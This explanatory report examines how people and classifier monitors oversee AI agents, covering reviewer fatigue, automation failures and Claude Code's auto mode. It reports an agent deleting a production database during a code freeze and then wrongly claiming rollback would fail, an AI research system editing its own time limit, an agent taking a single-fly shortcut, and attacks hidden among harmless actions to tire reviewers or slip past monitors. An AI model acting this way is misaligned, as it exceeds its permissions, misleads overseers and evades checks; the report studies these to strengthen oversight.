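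Yan's participants spent only about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or eight seconds each. But they saw few prompts, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions warranted refusal. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many technical ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but an organisation whose agent rarely errs should expect its reviewers to do worse than Yan's participants.

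### When more requests let more danger through

If each request for approval uses up some attention, a stricter gate could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this possibility. A guard program gives each action a risk score, lets those below a threshold run, and passes the rest to a person, which is known as escalation. After ℓ escalations, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

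r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before they tire. Until then, they catch every dangerous action. Each further review lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, that chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by a coding agent, after labelling 83 of them as needing approval or a block. For each capacity, the model finds the escalation rate that lets the fewest dangerous actions through.

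| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, but escalating too many tires the reviewer with harmless actions, making it more likely that a dangerous one arriving later is missed. The harm from escalating too much depends on the order in which actions arrive. Adding a review at the end of the queue never makes things worse in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. A company that can hold its invoices until the afternoon and put the riskiest first would avoid much of the problem, but an agent working on a live system produces its actions in whatever order the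 task requires.

An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% let no attacks succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, both guards failed equally often.

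Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed the fatigue curve, so the best rate falls below 100% because the formula makes reviewers tire. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that fits the curve to real reviewers. The labels are also open to dispute. Three AI personas that stood in for human annotators agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. A "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and a "cautious" one called 45 safe.

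A rough comparison with Anthropic's testers suggests that the formula's decline is plausible for people who tire quickly. The testers' detection rate fell by about 70% after 50 prompts, and the formula gives a fall of 80% at that point for a reviewer with a capacity of 10. But the formula's starting point of 100% is much too high, since the testers caught only about 17% of the commands early on. If even fresh reviewers miss most dangerous actions, following Turan's advice to escalate less will not be enough to make the gate safe.

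### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewers who no longer do the underlying work may slowly lose the ability to judge it, and a night's rest won't restore that ability as it can relieve fatigue. This is another of Bainbridge's ironies. Operators learn a process through use and feedback, and automation takes away their chance to practise.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is happening with AI agents, and summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". It says that people who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question a claim or build knowledge. An agent's user also has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy and anticipating where each step might lead.

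Poor oversight could make later agents harder to supervise, even if nobody intends this. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals of user approval. If tired users approve quickly, training may reward whatever made approval easy, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.

The evidence that supervising AI erodes people's skills is weaker than the argument for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that reported a risk of deskilling among colonoscopy doctors exposed to AI, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite developers who say they are losing touch with the code they review. The first two sources cover people who use AI in their own work, which is not quite the same as supervising an agent. The claim is plausible, but it still needs a study that follows agents' supervisors over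 time.

### Do experienced users watch better?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The best evidence for adaptation comes from Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, which found more interruptions among experienced users of Claude Code.

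The interruptions are weaker evidence that users catch errors than they first seem. In a sample of 500,000 that Anthropic sorted by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same figures and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even these users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

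Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have needed less help. But in the company's wider data, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, so they were least involved in the work an outsider would find hardest to check.

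The February study and the August experiment are consistent if experienced users have stopped reading individual prompts and instead follow the general direction of the work. That would be a sensible way to supervise an agent that drifts slowly towards the wrong design, because the user can stop it and undo the last half-hour of work. It would not protect them from a single command that deletes a database, which someone or something has to stop before it runs.

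### What brings detection back

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers add deliberate friction, such as asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's, and request review only for decisions that need a person. They suggest that organisations using agents schedule breaks and rotations, train reviewers, test them with planted errors, and avoid giving the job to anyone who benefits from a quick approval. There is still little direct evidence on how much these measures improve the supervision of agents.

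Some of the most relevant evidence is about feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the second round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

The effect of seeing the agent fail may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but the result suggests that a single warning at the start of a shift won't keep reviewers alert for long.

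Mitchell and colleagues base their case for breaks on earlier research into vigilance. Breaks make sense if fatigue causes reviewers to miss errors, though they can't raise detection above what a rested reviewer achieves. Turan's formula omits recovery because it counts every review since the start and never resets. An organisation could easily test short shifts by comparing detection early and late in a session.

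Better interfaces can eliminate one cause of error, prompts that don't make clear what the action will do. Yan's plain-language descriptions are an example, but all participants saw them, so the study can't show how much they helped. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. They cite research in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, but also early signs that users like such systems less. If a company adds such a step, its employees may look for ways around it.

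The experiment with silent defects suggests that training should focus on programming skill. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, and a correlation doesn't prove that a course would close the gap. Still, the result supports the proposal that reviewers should regularly do the underlying task without AI. This may preserve their skill, though nobody has yet shown that it restores a skill already lost.

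An organisation can measure how well its reviewers are doing by planting errors for them to find. Airport security systems already do this by adding images of fictional threats to X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to pass the tests instead of checking the work. Planted errors might help people find real ones by making errors less rare, but it is unclear whether they do.

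Reviewing 50 planted errors at three minutes each would take the payments company two and a half hours. If the reviewers caught 30, their detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If they caught only seven, or 14%, their review would probably prevent no more of the loss than the monitoring software, which prevents 15% and costs less.

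## Failures that monitoring sees too late or not at all

Even a reviewer who catches every error can be too late to prevent the harm. A person watching an agent has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Monitoring prevents the damage only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < t_damage,

where t_damage is the time from the error to harm that nobody can undo.

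The same times determine s, the share of a detected loss that the company averts in the payments example. If the harm builds up steadily over H hours and the four steps take C hours, the company averts 1 − C/H of it, or nothing if C is longer than H. If a wrong setting sends money to the wrong supplier at a steady rate over an eight-hour day, an employee who switches the agent off two hours after the first bad payment saves 75% of the money. If the agent instead makes one large transfer that becomes final within a minute, an employee who takes two hours to respond saves none of it.

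Monitoring can fail because a single step is too slow. A faster alarm doesn't help if the staff can't work out what it means, and if nobody notices the error, the other three steps never begin. Several of the best-documented failures come from older automated systems that were not AI agents but also acted without prior consent.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a fault in an order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. After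 retiring the function, Knight had moved the code that signaled to it when an order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Starting 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified the router and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so employees could not quickly tell where the large position came from.

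Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function too. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying these findings.

Noticing the problem therefore took little of the 45 minutes. Most of the time went to understanding it, deciding what to do and acting, while Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept the loss to around $50 million, though the real figure would have depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

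A hard limit on the router would have stopped the orders much faster than any employee could. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold short. If they grew steadily, they passed the account's $2 million limit within a second. Knight had not linked that limit to an automatic stop, although it had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. Human approval of each order would have been impractical, because the router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. But a hard limit would have left the faulty server in place and let the first wrong orders through. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event.

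### Drivers who did not take over

The driver of a partly automated car already sits at the controls and usually has seconds to react. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both involved a Ford using BlueCruise, a mode that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel. One Ford hit a stationary car in San Antonio at 74.7 mph, and the other hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Neither the drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered before impact.

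Moments before each crash, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the obstacle, although in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit the barriers. Someone driving manually probably had enough time to avoid the obstacle, but someone who first had to look up probably did not. The Ford driver in San Antonio was distracted by the infotainment screen, and the one in Philadelphia was impaired and probably using a phone. Ford's attention monitor restarted its timer after even a brief glance at the road, so a driver could repeatedly look away for long periods without getting a warning.

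Warnings do not always help either. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, a news article about the investigation, reports that the San Antonio driver received two alerts 30 seconds before the crash and did nothing. At its speed, the car covered about a kilometre in that time.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation for the US road safety regulator, analyses 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a highly automated system had been driving within the previous 30 seconds. In 38 of them, a car with a safety driver aboard to take over if necessary ran forwards into an object, a parked vehicle, a pedestrian or an animal. The system was still driving at impact in 21 of the 38, and the safety driver had deliberately switched it off in 10. A person whose job is to watch can therefore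 fail to intervene before impact, or intervene too late. The counts do not show how often takeovers succeed, because they leave out every crash that a safety driver prevented.

A lower speed would have given the Philadelphia driver more time. A car 100 metres from an obstacle reaches it in 3.1 seconds at 72.4 mph and in 5 seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB found that at the speed limit, the Ford's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Its recommendations include changing BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding. A speed cap takes one decision away from the car and makes the driver's task easier, but it would have made little difference in San Antonio, where the Ford was less than 5 mph over the limit. Removing BlueCruise altogether would have left an impaired driver at the wheel in Philadelphia.

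### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the production database, which holds a live app's data. A deletion takes a single command, and no supervisor can notice and stop it before it takes effect. The damage then depends on whether anyone can restore the data. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case in which Meta's alignment director watched an agent delete all her emails.

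Replit's agent gave the wrong answer to that question. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Lemkin wrote in a July 18 post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, that "the rollback did work". The deletion was reversible, but a user who believed the agent might never have tried to reverse it. A supervisor who relies on the agent to explain a failure may not get past the second step of the chain.

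The damage was also smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo, although it contained real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on July 20 that the deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had started to separate the databases. According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database and the published app uses another. In Passi and Singh's terms, the code freeze that the agent disregarded was only guidance, while the database separation is configuration.

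SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* also lists a planning-only mode, which lets users discuss the app with the agent without letting it change anything. A one-click restore covers database states as well as code, and the agent must have access to Replit's documentation so that it can suggest a rollback. The restore gives people more time to correct a mistake but does not reduce the agent's autonomy.

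Separate databases would have kept the agent away from Lemkin's live data, but they would not have made its report about the backup accurate. Faulty code can also still damage live data after someone publishes it. Planning-only mode protects users only while it is switched on.

### The right number by the wrong method

Lemkin could see that data was missing, but in a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent made an error that couldn't be seen in the result. The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those values across the group. Instead, it used only one fly, which had many labelled frames. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average,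 so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the researchers at first counted the task as a success.

Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, which is also the third fly's result. If the agent reports only that result, a reviewer who compares it with the known average finds nothing wrong. But the answer contains no information about how much the flies differ, and in the next experiment the agent could take the same shortcut and pick the fly that speeds up by 9.

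Another task required agents to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checks such work by plotting the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. This check can reveal that the agent has plotted the wrong data, but it doesn't reveal a one-frame shift, because the legs still alternate.

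A live feed of the agent's actions would probably not have helped much, because every step ran normally. The researchers found the single-fly shortcut when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. An approval gate for the final number would also have missed the error, because the number was acceptable.

Taking the choice of method away from the agent would have been more effective. The laboratory could have given it a tested function that averages each fly separately and let it do nothing else with the speeds. The researchers tested a related approach by comparing sparse prompts with detailed ones that supplied intermediate steps and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Writing out the method in advance also takes a scientist's time, and it would not prevent the one-frame shift, which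 is a mistake in carrying out the method.

The agent must also be unable to change the restrictions on its methods. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Fraud findings that took years to correct

Some errors stay hidden because the facts that would reveal them arrive months later. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. In many cases the program also made the fraud determination itself. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's final review of 62,784 unappealed cases, which allow a rare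 comparison between fully automated decisions and those that involved humans.

| How the case was decided | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Flagged by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives the program's error rate as 93%. That figure covers only some of the cases. It comes from a review the state had not finished when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported on it.

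According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The program could find an overpayment by comparing records, but wage records contain little evidence of intent.

Many cases also rested on misleading wage data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, traced 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight, averaging turns the pay into $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who sees only the averages will probably make the same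 mistake as the program, which may explain why the state reversed so many of the investigators' cases too.

If investigators had handled all 40,195 automated cases with their 44% error rate, there would have been about 16,500 fewer wrong findings. This assumes the two groups of cases were alike, though the state did not assign them at random. Even then, about 27,600 wrong findings would have remained. Investigators would have prevented more of them if they had been required to obtain the actual weekly wages and the claimant's explanation before accusing anyone of fraud.

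The delay made the errors more expensive. The program decided more than 1,800 of the reviewed cases a month until August 2015, when the state handed the decisions to trained staff. The review took another two years, and by its end the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement followed in 2024, after a wait of nearly nine years. A supervisor watching MiDAS in 2014 would have seen it process cases normally and, without the missing facts, could not have known how many of its findings were wrong.

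### Errors that come in clusters

One error can also make the next more likely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location, although it had already found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing from code it had inspected, but the step was there.

Yan and colleagues describe such clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. In its simplest form, the expected rate of errors at time t is

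λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i),

where μ is the background rate, t_i is the time of an earlier error, and φ is the increase that this error causes, which fades with time. If each error leads to an average of 0.5 further errors, one original error produces 1/(1 − 0.5), or two, errors in total. Supervision that cuts the average to 0.25 reduces the total to about 1.3.

Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict new ones. They used 163 sessions in five software projects from AgentLogs, a collection of coding agents' records, and kept 78 of those sessions, with 52 errors, for testing. They also used 950 runs from ODCV-Bench, in which agents had to balance a goal against constraints. The agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions, or 3%.

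In both AgentLogs and ODCV-Bench, a model that used the history of errors predicted better than an otherwise identical model without it. For the timing of errors in AgentLogs, the gain was 10.0 nats (90% interval: 3.0 to 17.6). Nats here measure, on a logarithmic scale, the probability a model assigned to what happened. If 10.0 nats is the total for all 52 errors, the model with history assigned about 21% more probability per error to the observed timing. On ODCV-Bench, the gain was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

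These gains are useful but modest, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The error labels are provisional, and some model selection preceded the final test. The results also don't prove that one error caused the next, since a difficult stretch of work could cause several errors independently.

Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which a learning program decided when to pass control between an agent and a person assisted by AI. The score rises with the quality of the project and falls with operating costs, risk and handovers. The size of a score has no meaning outside the simulation.

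| Who has control | Score when the agent starts | Score when the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, using the error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switches, without the timing of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent throughout | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Person throughout | Not applicable | −96.0 |

Temporarily reducing autonomy worked better than either permanent arrangement when the program used the history. When the person started in control, switching without using the history worked worse than leaving them in control throughout.

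The best division of work depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that the agent started, the person had control for 0.9% of the time when errors spread half as strongly as in the main simulation, and 73.6% when they spread 1.5 times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its main value cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An organisation would have to estimate both quantities for its own agents before it could use such a policy.

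The simulation assumes that checking reduces the spread of errors and that the supervisor learns about each error promptly. A history of known errors would never have included the one-fly shortcut, and would have included MiDAS's wrong findings only years later. The simulation also doesn't include an emergency stop. Handing control to a person after a burst of errors may prevent later errors, but it can't prevent the first one, so it would not have saved Lemkin's database if the deletion had been the first error anyone noticed. Yan and colleagues themselves treat permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

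### More agents than a reviewer can follow

When several agents work together, errors can spread between them. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a project in which agents have their own computers and share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, each spending more than eight hours.

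People noticed the error, understood it and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list. The agents kept searching until a person stepped in.

More agents also mean more work for each reviewer. If each agent works at the same pace, twenty produce five times as many actions as four. The number of pairs that might exchange information grows faster, from 6 to 190. A reviewer may have to read several agents' records to understand one decision, so the time per review can rise along with the number of reviews. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation and warn that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

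They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and regularly measuring how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents keeps their work within what people can check, but it sacrifices some of the output that made the agents worth using.

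In AI Village, a rule requiring every shared file to record its source would have made the empty file easier to recognise. If Claude had not been allowed to create shared files, it could not have made the invented list look like evidence. Neither restriction would have stopped o3 from inventing the list or repeating it in the chat. The project eventually banned o3, but only after the model had spread false information for months.

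### Where monitoring works well

Monitoring works best when errors show up quickly and people can reverse them easily. Reid and colleagues regard software as unusually suitable for agents because programs can check much of the output and mistakes surface early. A developer who lets an agent work on a separate copy of the code can discard faulty work before it reaches a customer, although tests won't reveal every defect. In law, by contrast, checking an answer requires a qualified practitioner. The ratings below are rough judgements, and they can change with the setting, as the two rows on coding show.

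| Domain | Time until harm | Reversibility | Ease of checking | Value of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding on a separate copy, with tests | Hours or days, until release | High | High for whatever the tests cover | High |
| Filling a shopping cart before payment | Minutes, until payment | High | High | High |
| Coding with access to a live database | Less than a second | High with a working backup, otherwise low | High, since missing data is obvious | Low before the damage, useful for recovery |
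| Routing stock orders | Less than a second | Low | High if software compares orders in and out | Low for people, high for automatic limits |
| Hands-free driving | Seconds | None after a serious crash | High for an attentive driver | Uncertain, because attention lapses |
| Scientific data analysis | Weeks or months | High until others rely on the result | Low from the result alone | Low without a review of the method |
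| Legal research | Days or weeks | High until a lawyer relies on it | Low without a qualified reader | Low without a qualified reader |
| Benefit fraud decisions | Days or weeks | Partial, since refunds can take years | Low until wages and intent are known | Low |
| Many agents sharing files | Minutes to days | Varies | Low, because the evidence is scattered | Falls as agents are added |

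## When software does the monitoring

An automatic limit would have stopped Knight Capital's router long before its staff could. Software can guard against AI agents' errors in a similar way, by checking each action before it runs and blocking any error it detects. The agent still acts without a person's consent, so this is continuous monitoring, not an approval gate.

In the payments example, that raises s, the share of a detected loss that the company averts, from 0.3 to 1, so the cost of a monitored payment becomes m + pL(1 − d). If the program still costs $0.50 a payment and catches 83% of errors, a rate Anthropic has reported for its own coding monitor, the total is $7.30 a payment, compared with $20 if a person reviews every payment. The program stays cheaper as long as it catches more than about 51% of errors. Whether real monitors catch that many depends heavily on which errors occur.

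### From a proposed action to a verdict

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete some of them. The command then goes through these steps:

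1. Claude Code compares it with permission rules that the user or their organisation has set. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. If no rule applies, read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder run without a check. Developers can inspect and undo those edits later.
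3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier. Its first pass gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags the command, a second pass reasons about it at greater length and may clear it.
4. An approved command runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The classifier would block this deletion, because nobody could reverse it and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
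5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the user starts getting prompts again. Auto mode resumes once they approve the action in question.

The last step needs a user to be present. According to Anthropic's documentation, in an unattended run with nobody to prompt, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action, and it keeps hostile text in a file or web page that the agent reads from reaching the classifier directly. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

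Users can lift many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add to these prohibitions. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the organisation's central settings. The rule applies before the classifier runs, and developers can't override it.

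*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that in auto mode, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude can now send emails, manage calendars and edit shared files if an organisation allows it. Nobody can undo a sent email the way a developer can undo an edit, and Anthropic's published safety data for auto mode covers only Claude Code.

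### How often monitors catch dangerous actions

The 83% comes from a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

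Unclear consent caused much more trouble in the first independent evaluation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 actions in the study were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Even among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from normal traffic, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, people often give vague instructions, and the misses in Anthropic's test had a similar cause.

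Anthropic made some of those changes after a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

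Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks Anthropic had studied, so the unseen ones are a fairer test. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 7.8% of them. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor, called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720, and the agent stopped to ask a person only three times. In a separate test, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an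 agent exceeded its instructions. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, though approval fatigue makes users' approval weak evidence that the requests were safe.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that it never checks what happens inside the sandbox. OpenAI uses Auto-review with a sandbox and restricted network access.

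| Source | Monitor | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, with Apollo | Auto mode, after changes | Artificial attacks in coding sessions | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review | Artificial cases of exceeding instructions | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August | Auto mode | 1,053 commands also shown to testers | 11% |
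| Anthropic, March | Auto mode | 52 real cases of exceeding instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Auto mode | Risky actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

An organisation can't apply a detection rate from this table directly to its own agent. If the payments monitor missed 81% of errors, each payment would cost $32.90, and full human review would again be cheaper.

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each, using instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without a monitor, so most of the difference seems to come from the models. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The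 software developer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic has solved the problem.

### What flagged sessions can show

Data from real use avoid the problem of artificial attacks, but they make a fair comparison harder. Anthropic reported rates of serious unintended harm of 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. These rates come from flagged sessions in May and June 2026, on accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action and how severe any harm was. Harm counted as "serious" if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

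These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in 60 of each. If the safety systems flag 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally dangerous. If the systems instead flag a smaller share of auto mode sessions than of manual ones, the reported gap could understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions flagged in each mode.

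Some users also seem to choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode, because the grader may miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

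The August experiment supports the same conclusion and avoids the first two problems, because people and the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar sessions to each mode to measure how much harm auto mode prevents in real use.

*RADAR at Meta* (2026), a commentary on Meta's automatic code review, reports that the system approved more than 331,000 changes and that these had production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of human-reviewed code. Selection probably also affects this figure. The system considers risk when it approves changes, so people presumably reviewed more of the dangerous ones.

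### What a monitor can miss

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that AI companies often build monitors from their own models. Auto mode's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, so one Claude model usually checks another, and sometimes the same model is both agent and monitor. If both have learned the same wrong assumption, the monitor may approve an action for the same reason the agent proposed it.

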